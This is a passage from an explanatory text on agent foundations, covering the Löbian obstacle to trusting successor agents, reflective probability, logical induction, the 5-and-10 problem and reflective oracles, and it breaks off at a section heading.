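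Suppose an agent must choose one setting for a reservoir's gates, and G is "the reservoir does not overflow this winter". If the agent finds no proof for any setting, it leaves the gates open, which is safe but wastes water. It can choose the setting today or leave the choice to a successor, which will know more about the weather and have more time to think. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same S.

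S proves, from the successor's code, that the successor chooses a setting b only if S proves "if b, then G". To approve the successor, today's agent must get from "S proves 'if b, then G'" to "if b, then G". Anyone who trusts S accepts this step, but by Löb's theorem, S proves the step for a given b only if it already proves "if b, then G". Today's agent would therefore have to find a proof for every setting that the successor might choose, doing the successor's work in advance. It can't easily rule out the other settings either, because to show that S contains no proof of "if b, then G", it would have to prove that S is consistent.

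A consistent S also cannot prove "if S proves P, then P" for every statement P, because it would then prove its own consistency, which no consistent S does.

The agent cannot avoid the problem by predicting the successor's choices in detail, because if it could, it would not need a successor that reasons better than it does. In a 2015 MIRI report, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares therefore concentrate on reasoning about successors in general terms, which they call *Vingean reflection* after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People reason this way when they expect a strong chess program to beat a beginner, although they cannot predict its moves.

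### Each successor needs a weaker system

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom "if S₀ proves P, then P" for every statement P, and construct S₂ from S₁ in the same way. All three systems are sound. Suppose agent A₂ uses S₂, A₁ uses S₁ and A₀ uses S₀.

1. A₁ considers building A₀. A₀ will choose a setting b only if S₀ proves "if b, then G". The added axioms allow S₁ to conclude "if b, then G". So S₁ proves that building A₀ leads to G, and A₁ can approve it.
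2. A₂ considers building A₁. A₁ will act only if S₁ proves that the action leads to G. S₂ proves that whatever S₁ proves is true, so A₂ can approve A₁ without knowing whether A₁ will set the gates or build A₀.
3. A₀ considers building a copy of itself. S₀ does not prove that whatever S₀ proves is true, so A₀ cannot approve the copy and must set the gates itself.

Peano arithmetic does prove the soundness of some weaker systems, which allow induction only for simpler statements, but these run out too.

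Each agent in the chain can prove less than the one before it, even if it is faster and better informed. For example, A₁ can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in S₀ never halts, but A₀ cannot. If the safety of some setting depended on this fact, A₁ could approve the setting and A₀ could not.

Starting with S₁₀₀ allows a hundred handovers, so whoever builds the first agent has to choose the maximum number. The first agent could instead use a system that combines all of S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, but its successor would have to use one particular Sₙ, which allows only n more handovers.

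Even a small improvement, such as a faster search for proofs, uses up a level. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the Löbian obstacle and contrast it with the opposite failure, in which an agent trusts its successors too easily.

### A chain that never ends, and a button that nobody presses

Herreshoff and Fallenstein looked for sequences of systems that would let the handovers continue forever. In one such sequence, each Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and each Tₙ can verify this for its own n, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so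 on.

All these systems are consistent if set theory is, but they are not sound. Suppose someone must press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. The agent on day n uses Tₙ. It waits if it finds a proof that a successor will press the button, and otherwise presses it.

1. The agent on day n + 1 either presses the button or waits.
2. If it waits, Tₙ₊₁ has proved that a later agent will press the button.
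3. Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So Tₙ proves that in either case someone will press the button after day n.
4. The agent on day n finds this proof and waits.

This happens every day, so no agent ever presses the button, although every Tₙ proves that one will. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. Each agent is justified in waiting if its successor's system is sound, but the sequence has no last system whose soundness could support all the others.

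### Trust with an unknown deadline

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a remedy, based on an idea of Fallenstein's, that lets every agent use the same sound system. The system is Peano arithmetic with an added symbol K, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For every statement φ(K), it has the axiom "if K > 0 and this system proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1)". An agent can therefore rely on the system's proofs, but each time it does so, its conclusion is about K − 1 instead of K.

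The axioms are true for every number K, by induction. They are vacuously true for K = 0. If they are true for K = 5, then everything the system proves is true for K = 5, which is what it means for the axioms to be true for K = 6. The same reasoning applies from each number to the next.

Now suppose that agents set the reservoir gates every day, and an agent chooses a setting only if the system proves that the reservoir will not overflow during the next K days. If it has no such proof, it opens the gates for good. Today's agent can approve an exact copy of itself for tomorrow:

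- If K = 0, there is nothing to prove.
- If K > 0, tomorrow's agent will have a proof that covers K days from tomorrow. The axiom turns this into a guarantee for K − 1 days from tomorrow. Today's agent proves separately that today is safe, and together this makes K days from today.

An outsider can see that the guarantee holds for every K and conclude that the reservoir never overflows. The agents cannot prove this, because K might be 0, in which case the axioms imply nothing about tomorrow. The remedy works for goals that one can divide into days, such as avoiding floods, but it gives an agent no guarantee about the whole future.

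The remedy also prevents procrastination. If the goal is to press the button within K days, the system does not prove that waiting is acceptable, because K might be 0. The agent therefore presses the button at once, even if waiting for a better-informed successor would be harmless.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and economists often describe rational agents with axioms about knowledge and belief instead of proofs in a particular system. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the most popular of these axioms lead to a contradiction if the agents can consider sentences about their own beliefs. Three common assumptions match the conditions for Löb's theorem, with "believes" in place of "proves":

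- If an agent believes P and believes "if P, then Q", it believes Q.
- It believes every theorem of the logic (the rule of *necessitation*).
- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P (*positive introspection*).

So an agent that believes "if I believe P, then P" also believes P. The standard logic of belief, KD45, adds that agents never believe a contradiction. By necessitation, each agent believes that it never believes a contradiction, so the logic is inconsistent for the same reason that a formal system is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency.

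Logics of knowledge fail even more directly. They assume that whatever an agent knows is true, so "if I know P, then P" is a theorem for every P, and the agent therefore knows every P. This problem affects S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, and S4, which Jaakko Hintikka proposed. It also affects a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. In the first logic, an agent believes P only if it does not believe that it doesn't know P. The second requires only that the agent not *know* that it doesn't know P. Ahrenbach prefers dropping positive introspection to allowing agents to know falsehoods or believe contradictions.

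For knowledge, Ahrenbach's logics give up too little to avoid paradox if they allow self-reference of the following kind. Let D be the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew D, D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D. That is D itself, so D is a theorem, and by necessitation the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a version of this paradox in 1960. It uses only necessitation and the principle that whatever is known is true, and Ahrenbach keeps both.

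Giving up positive introspection works better for belief. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard showed in 1987 that a notion of truth can consistently obey the remaining rules for belief, even for sentences about itself. Giving up the rule is also realistic, since people fail to notice some of their beliefs. But an agent that believes exactly what S proves cannot give up positive introspection, because provability in S always has this property.

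An agent cannot trust its future reasoning even if we drop positive introspection. To trust it, the agent would have to believe "if I believe P, then P" for every P. Let E be "I do not believe this sentence", and suppose the agent believes "if I believe E, then E". The agent also believes that E holds exactly when it does not believe E. From these two beliefs it concludes that it does not believe E, and therefore it believes E. By necessitation, it also believes that it believes E, and therefore that E is false. The agent now believes a contradiction, and the argument does not use positive introspection.

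### Agents that make mistakes

Löb's theorem applies to an agent whose conclusions are the theorems of a consistent system, but real reasoners make mistakes. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) proves that fallible agents also face a limit on how fully they can understand their own reasoning.

The theorem concerns an agent and a program Q that answers questions about whether other programs halt. Q may answer wrongly or not at all. Suppose the agent can do the following:

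- It can prove, for every such question, whether Q gives a wrong answer.
- It can prove what Q answers, whenever a proof of this exists.
- It can draw a few simple conclusions from these proofs.

Charlesworth shows that the agent can then find a question that it answers correctly, with a proof, and that Q does not. The question is whether a program Q′ halts. Q′ is a version of the contrary agent that runs Q on this question and does the opposite of what Q answers. Q either answers wrongly or gives no answer, and the agent can prove which. If Q answers, the agent can prove what the answer is, and the opposite is correct. If Q gives no answer, Q′ never halts, and the agent can prove that.

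Now suppose that Q gives exactly the agent's answers. The agent would have to answer the question about Q′ correctly while Q did not, which is impossible. So no agent can prove all these things about the program that produces its own answers. This conclusion holds even if the agent is wrong about infinitely many other matters or contradicts itself. It requires only that the agent's proofs about Q be correct and that the system in which it gives them prove only truths of arithmetic.

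Charlesworth connects this to the ancient advice to know oneself. The connection relies on the computer scientist Donald Knuth's thesis that people understand something only once they can teach it to a computer. The theorem sets a demanding standard, however, since the agent has to determine for every possible question whether its program errs. Suppose an agent first runs any program it is asked about for a million steps, and answers "halts" if the program stops. It can prove that its answers are correct for every program that stops within that time.

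### Agents that compare expected utilities

Most decision theorists describe agents that maximise expected utility and do not wait for proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when such an agent trusts its later self, which they define as not preferring to modify it. Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust because, as Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013, the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

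The first result from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy, a response to everything it might observe, at the start. Suppose one policy includes rewriting the agent's code tomorrow, and another produces the same behavior without the rewrite. If the world responds only to behavior, the two are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the later agent makes no decisions of its own.

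The paper's main theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time without knowing what its other responses will be. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, just as the twins who choose between 5 and 10 dollars can both choose the 5. It would then gain from a modification that corrected its responses, so the theorem has to assume that there are no such problems. It also assumes that each modification changes only one response.

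The most demanding assumption Demski and colleagues make is that the agent has enough confidence in its later choice to value it at least as highly as the best action it could name today. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Without this assumption, the agent may prefer to modify itself. For example, an agent might value one future action at 6 and another at 5, and plan to take whichever it calculates to be better. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that a calculation error will make it choose the worse action, leaving the choice until later is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8, so it would rather modify itself now to take the first action.

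A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most some amount (0.2 in the example), it expects to gain at most that amount from modifying itself. The follow-up also shows that, under several further conditions, the average shortfall tends to zero for a suitable agent that learns from its rewards.

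However, a long-run average gives little protection against an early mistake. An agent might permanently modify itself on the third day, while its estimates were still poor. Demski and colleagues note that agents cannot learn from experience how good such permanent changes are, because they never see all the consequences in finite time.

### Whether an agent needs such a proof

One objection is that nobody requires a proof of soundness in ordinary life. People leave decisions until tomorrow, and engineers rely on software they have tested thoroughly. An agent could likewise approve a successor that has performed well so far. In their 2015 report, Fallenstein and Soares also consider it unlikely that real agents will act only on formal proofs.

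A defender of this research can reply that small risks add up over many handovers. If each handover has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of completing 1,000 handovers without one is about 37%. Tests also show how a successor behaves in situations its builders thought of, but a more capable successor may face new ones.

This reply is an argument for high reliability, not for certainty. If the first handover has a 0.5% chance of failure, the second 0.25%, and the chance keeps halving with each later handover, the total risk over an endless chain is at most 1%. Such estimates are hard to justify, because an agent that reasons badly may also judge its successors badly.

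The designers could also write a rule that lets an agent build exact copies of itself without a proof. In the first reservoir example, the designers can use set theory to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, and therefore that any setting a copy chooses will be safe, however many handovers come first. But the rule would also let the agents with the button wait forever, and it gives an agent no way to approve a successor with a better design than its own.

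## Probabilities for statements about oneself

A search for a proof of "A()=1" either succeeds or fails. An agent that uses probabilities can instead be 70% sure that it will return 1. This weakens several limits on self-prediction but raises the question of how well an agent can know its own probabilities.

### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be the sentence "the probability I assign to this sentence is below ½". An agent that always knows its own probabilities exactly cannot settle on a probability for G. If it gives G a probability below ½, it can see that G is true, so it should give G probability 1. If it gives G a probability of ½ or more, it can see that G is false, so it should give G probability 0.

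The truth value of G flips when the probability the agent assigns to G crosses ½, like the behavior of an agent that reacts to forecasts at a sharp threshold. The agent can avoid this problem by being slightly unsure what probability it assigns to G, so that it cannot tell whether that probability is above or below ½.

### The reflection principle

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made this idea precise in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that an expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences.

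Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent actually assigns to a sentence φ, and prob(φ) for the symbol that stands for this number inside the language. P must be *coherent*: it gives every theorem of S probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). The *reflection principle* then says, for all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < prob(φ) < b) = 1.

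For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, the agent is certain that prob(φ) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It need not be certain that prob(φ) is exactly 0.7.

In this notation, G says that prob(G) < ½. There are three cases:

- If P(G) were below ½, the agent would be certain that prob(G) is below ½. That is what G says, so P(G) would be 1, a contradiction.
- If P(G) were above ½, the agent would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0, again a contradiction.
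- If P(G) is exactly ½, there is no contradiction. The agent is certain that prob(G) is extremely close to ½, and gives a 50% chance to its being slightly below.

"Slightly" here means by less than any ordinary positive number. Some models of the axioms contain such infinitesimal differences, just as some models of S contain infinitely large numbers. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses a threshold of 0.3. The agent then assigns about a 30% chance to its probability for the sentence being slightly under 0.3, and a 70% chance to it being slightly over.

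The intervals must be open. If the principle used ≤ in place of <, a and b could both be ½. An agent with P(G) = ½ would then have to be certain that prob(G) is exactly ½, which would make G false and P(G) zero.

### Why such probabilities exist, and why no program computes them

The proof shows that some assignment of probabilities describes itself correctly. It matches each coherent P with the set of all coherent assignments Q that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b, with prob written in place of P. At least one such Q exists, because S has no axioms about prob and the symbol can therefore stand for any numbers. There are usually many, so the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that lead from each point to a set of points. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, and this P satisfies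 the reflection principle.

The theorem has a continuity condition, which again requires open intervals. Suppose assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on approach P, and each Pₙ has a matching Qₙ that is certain of the facts about Pₙ. If the Qₙ approach some Q, then Q must be certain of the facts about P. Open intervals meet this condition because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on so does Pₙ(φ), and the Qₙ are certain that it does, so Q is too. Exact values can fail the condition. If the Pₙ(φ) are 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, they approach 0.5 but never equal it, so no Qₙ has to be certain that the value is 0.5, and Q may not be certain of it either.

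According to the announcement, this argument does not show how to compute P. No program can estimate P to within ¼, because an agent A could run that program on "A()=1" and return 1 if the estimate is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A always halts, so S proves what it returns, and P assigns "A()=1" probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The estimate is wrong by at least ½ in either case. This applies to every coherent assignment, whether or not it satisfies the reflection principle.

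*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P must give probability 0 to the claim that prob is coherent and obeys a reflection principle. Let H be the sentence "prob(H) < 1".

1. If P(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain that prob(H) < 1, which is H, so P(H) would be 1. Therefore P(H) = 1.
2. The agent is thus certain that prob(H) < 1, though only by an infinitesimal amount.
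3. If prob obeyed the reflection principle, it would give probability 1 to "prob(H) < 1". If it were also coherent, it would give probability 1 to H.
4. This contradicts prob(H) < 1, so the agent is certain that prob lacks at least one of these properties.

The situation resembles Gödel's second theorem, but is in one way worse, because P assigns probability 0 to a true description of itself, whereas a sound S only fails to prove its own consistency.

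Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) takes a different approach, giving some sentences only a range of probabilities. The principle that an agent knows its own probabilities then applies only where it is *true* that the agent assigns a given probability.

### A market in mathematical statements

Coherence is too strict a standard for a real reasoner. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. It must also be certain of the output of every program that halts, before anyone runs it. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty that more thinking could remove without any new observation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts this uncertainty with the all-or-nothing proof searches of programs like FairBot, and presents *logical induction* as one way to handle it.

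*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 70% that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover lists more and more theorems of S. By day n it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

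Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is a program that computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without bound. The theorems revealed so far determine which gains and losses are still possible.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share every day never risks more than $5. From day 10 on, it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every theorem prover of this kind. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that the choice of polynomial time is not crucial. Stricter limits on the traders would give a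 faster but less capable inductor.

### How the prices are set

The prices must account for trades that depend on the prices. Let χ be the sentence "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would trade at every price and always be right. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For instance, a trader might buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51 cents, with its order changing steadily from one to the other and reaching zero at 50 cents.

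The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one, with a budget for each that limits its losses. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader cannot profit:

1. Start with any prices, and add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell. If the result is below 0 or above 1, replace it with 0 or 1.
2. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some prices stay the same under this adjustment.
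3. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain.

A program might not find these prices exactly, but it can try fractions until the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most $1. This search makes the algorithm extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

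### Predicting programs before they finish

A logical inductor can predict many outputs long before anyone could calculate them. Suppose an efficient algorithm generates the code of agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and each agent eventually returns 1. The price of "Aₙ()=1" on day n then tends to $1 as n grows, even if the nth agent needs far more than n days to finish. If the price kept falling to 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the agent to finish, and make 10 cents.

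If S is consistent, then for any computable function f, the inductor's price for "S has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to $1 as n grows. The price of "S is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because S neither proves nor refutes that sentence.

None of these results bounds how long the prices take to become accurate, and an inductor could be wrong about the first million agents and still meet the definition.

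### Prices that refer to themselves

Let Aₙ be an agent that looks up the day-n price of "Aₙ()=1" and returns 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. This is the contrary agent with a price in place of a prediction. The price tends to 50 cents. If it kept falling to 45 cents, a trader could buy at those times and collect $1 for each share once the theorem prover had worked out that day's price. If it kept rising to 55 cents, a trader could profit by selling.

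The threshold can also be a value other than one half. For sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price approaches 80 cents as n grows, and the proportion of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again.

The price on any day is an ordinary fraction, with no infinitesimals involved, so each sentence is either true or false, and anyone with enough time can find out which. But the price is so close to the threshold that no efficient trader can reliably tell in advance which side it will be on. The inductor still learns its own prices to within a small margin. If the price of some sentence on day n is between 60 and 70 cents, and not too close to either end, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it is in that range. As n grows, the required distance from the ends and the remaining doubt both shrink to zero.

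### What the self-trust theorem says

Löb's theorem keeps S from proving that whatever it proves is true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker form of self-trust for logical inductors. Suppose an inductor now assigns a conjecture a probability of 20%. Their theorem implies, roughly, that this probability would be at least 95% on the assumption that the inductor will later assign the conjecture a probability above 95%. A related theorem shows that the inductor's current probability is close to the probability it expects, on average, to assign later.

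The theorem holds in the limit for sequences of questions, so it guarantees nothing about a particular question on a particular day. It describes what the inductor expects of its later beliefs, but does not guarantee that those beliefs will be correct. It also does not cover the later self's actions, which an agent would have to trust as well before leaving a decision to that self.

The assumption about the later probability also must not have a sharp threshold. Let φ be the sentence "tomorrow's probability for φ will be below 50%". If we assume that tomorrow's probability will be 50% or more, φ is false, so the inductor should give it a probability near 0 rather than 50% or more. The theorem avoids this case by counting probabilities just above the threshold only partly. On the assumption that tomorrow's probability will be very close to 50%, the inductor gives φ a probability of roughly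 one half.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by relying most on the methods that have predicted well so far. The more recent *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) instead studies estimates based on arguments about the particular quantity in question. Two expressions count as independent unless an argument shows otherwise.

### Actions with infinitesimal probability

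An agent cannot calculate the expected utility of an action that it is certain not to take, because the formula would divide by zero. The chicken rule is a proposed remedy in which the agent immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero.

This rule helps less than one might hope under the reflection principle of 2013. Suppose P("A()=a") = 0. The principle makes the agent certain that prob("A()=a") is below 0.01, below 0.0001 and so on, but not that it is exactly 0. If it were exactly 0, the rule would make the agent take a, and the agent is certain that it will not take a, so it concludes that prob("A()=a") is positive but infinitesimal. The agent can now divide by prob("A()=a"), but the reflection principle does not determine the resulting ratio of two infinitesimals.

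In an example from a reader of Yudkowsky's announcement, G is now the sentence "prob(G) < 0.1", which has probability 0.1. Action 1 yields 10 if G is false and 0 if G is true, and action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take action 2, and that G is true in 60% of the infinitesimal share of cases where it takes action 1. Action 1 then appears to be worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes action 2. These probabilities satisfy the reflection principle because so few cases barely change the overall probability of G.

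### A rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem

A similar problem arises with a logical inductor, even though its prices are ordinary fractions. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between a 5-dollar and a 10-dollar bill, taking whichever has the higher expected utility according to a logical inductor.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get 5 dollars if it takes the 5, and nothing if it takes the 10. Each bet is void if its condition turns out to be false. The trader is rich enough to set the market's expectations, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bet about the 5 is accurate, and its bet about the 10 is void. The trader loses nothing, so it can make the same bets in every later round. The agent therefore always takes the 5, even though no trader exploits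 the market.

In the comments, one reader proposed making the market always give each action at least a small probability. Another replied that this would not help, because the trader loses money only if the agent takes the 10. Proofs do help in this example, because the payoffs follow from the code of the world. An inductor that gave proved statements probability 1 and respected simple logic would expect 10 dollars from taking the 10. But agents need an inductor mainly for worlds in which they cannot find such proofs in time.

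### What exploration costs

Garrabrant's next remedy is *forced exploration*, in which the agent takes each action at unpredictable times with a small probability ε. Whenever the agent takes the 10, the rich trader loses its bet. Eventually the agent takes the 10 in nearly every round in which it doesn't explore.

One drawback of exploration is that some actions are dangerous. An agent that explores a disastrous action once in every 10,000 decisions will take it about 100 times in a million decisions. The agent could explore less often over time, but an agent that never stops exploring an action will eventually take it, even if it is fatal.

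Random exploration can also mislead an agent about which action is better. This happens when another program predicts the agent, and Garrabrant shows that it also happens when the predictor is the agent's own inductor. Suppose that, besides the bill it takes, the agent receives $100 times the probability that the inductor gives to its taking the 5. If the agent takes the 5 in 99% of rounds, the inductor learns this, and the agent gets 5 + 99 = 104 dollars in a typical round. When it explores the 10, it gets 10 + 99 = 109 dollars, because the inductor did not predict the exploration. The agent learns that the 10 is better and switches to it. The inductor then learns about the switch, and the agent gets 10 + 1 = 11 dollars in a typical round.

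### When an agent learns a fact too early

In Garrabrant's other obstacle, an agent is worse off because it knows something. Let b be a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward, say $100, provided a powerful predictor expects it to take the $5 *when b is 0*. The predictor knows how the agent reasons but will not learn b until much later.

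| What the agent does | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows b and always takes the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not know b and takes the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Takes the 5 if b = 0 and the 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

An agent that does not yet know b learns to take the 5. The predictor can foresee when the agent will explore, so the agent finds that taking the 5 tends to come with the reward.

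An agent that already knows b learns to take the 10. If b is 0, no reward is available, so the 10 is worth more. If b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with b = 0, which its present choice does not affect. It therefore earns 10 on average instead of 55. Before learning b, it would have wanted to commit to taking the 5 if b turned out to be 0, so it has a reason to replace its decision procedure.

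People face the same problem when they keep secrets. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does so, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses only 25 cents per game.

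Under updateless decision theory, an agent decides what to do after each possible observation before it observes anything, which gives the best result in both games. To do this, the agent needs beliefs from before it learned b. An ordinary probabilistic agent can use its *prior*, the probabilities it started with, which already cover every possibility and all of its logical consequences. A logical inductor has no such prior. It could use its prices from an earlier day, but if b was still unknown that day, it may not have worked out the consequences of its actions either. Garrabrant writes that nobody knows how to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty.

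## Reflective oracles and learning agents that predict their own actions

A logical inductor's prices become accurate only in the long run, and nobody can say how long that will take. A *reflective oracle* is an idealised device that gives correct probabilities at once, even for programs that consult the oracle about themselves. No program can do what it does, and it must sometimes answer at random.

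### Questions about programs that use the same oracle

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but it cannot predict every program that uses a halting oracle, because such a program could query the oracle about itself and do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A stronger oracle could predict these programs, but not all programs that use the stronger oracle, and so on. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) instead defines a single oracle that answers questions about programs with access to that same oracle.

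The programs may toss coins, so their outputs can be random. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. If M is sure to halt and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1, for "yes".
- If it is below p, the oracle answers 0, for "no".
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

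The oracle has more freedom if M might run forever. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5, but the rules don't determine its answers for p from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, it may assign the remaining 0.2 probability to either output.

A program can find M's probability to any precision by querying the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. It does not need to run M, so two programs can query the oracle about each other without an endless regress.

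### The contrary program

The following program, A, asks the oracle O whether it is more likely to return 1 than 0, and does the opposite:

```
def A():
    me = GetSelf()
    if O(me, 0.5) == 1:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. A then returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q were below ½, A would return 1 with probability above ½. The oracle would then have to answer 1 every time, so q would be 1, a contradiction.
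- If q were above ½, A would return 1 with probability below ½. The oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so q would be 0, again a contradiction.
- If q is ½, A returns 1 with probability exactly ½. The oracle may then answer at random, so there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with 0 or 1 with equal probability, so A also returns each bit with probability ½. If A asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, and A would return 1 with probability 0.3.

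Separate calls to the oracle give independent answers, even to the same question, so someone who guessed A's next output from the oracle's answer would be right only half the time.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, like the proof of the reflection principle for probabilities. It starts with two tables of guesses. One lists, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other lists, for every program at every stage of its run, the probability that it will return 1. The proof then revises both tables:

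1. In the table of answers, write 1 wherever the program's listed probability is above the threshold and 0 wherever it is below. Where the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.
2. In the table of programs, look one step ahead. A program that is about to return 1 gets probability 1. A program that is about to toss a coin gets the average of the probabilities for the two possible next stages. A program that is about to call the oracle also gets an average, weighted by the probabilities in the table of answers.

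By Kakutani's theorem, some pair of tables is among its own revisions, and that pair describes a reflective oracle. The freedom in the first step is necessary because, if the oracle had to answer 0 whenever the probability equalled the threshold, no answer to the contrary program's question would be consistent.

This proof gives no method for finding the tables. Fallenstein and colleagues give a second proof that does for a finite set of questions, provided the programs ask only questions from the set and never more than some fixed number of them. They construct a game in which one player stands for each question. If the player for (M, p) chooses 0, its payoff is p. If it chooses 1, its expected payoff is the probability that M returns 1. In a Nash equilibrium, the player therefore chooses 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below. Further players supply the independent answers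 that the programs need. Any method for finding Nash equilibria then finds the oracle's answers. For the contrary program, which asks one question, the game has three players.

### An agent that asks one question

Fallenstein and colleagues also show how an agent can choose an action with a single call to the oracle. Suppose action 0 pays 20 dollars and action 1 pays 15, and count 100 dollars as a utility of 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

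(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

Here E returns 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½, and takes the action whose number the oracle gives. Because 0.475 is less than ½, the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars.

If the utilities are equal, E returns 1 with probability exactly ½ and the oracle picks an action arbitrarily, so the agent can still act.

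Writing E requires a program W that takes an action and returns what would happen if the agent took it. The agent therefore never relies on a proof of "if A()=a then U()=u", so spurious proofs cannot mislead it. But whoever writes W must decide which parts of the world change with the action. Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, so W replaces only the agent's own output. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a second copy of the agent, W leaves that copy's output unchanged, and the agent takes both boxes.

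The world may contain other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match, the second if they differ. If both were ordinary programs that predicted each other correctly, the loser would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each shows heads with probability ½, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any game with finitely many players and actions, the agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions by the rules. The oracle supplies the randomness, so the players can be ordinary parts of the world.

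### Several correct oracles

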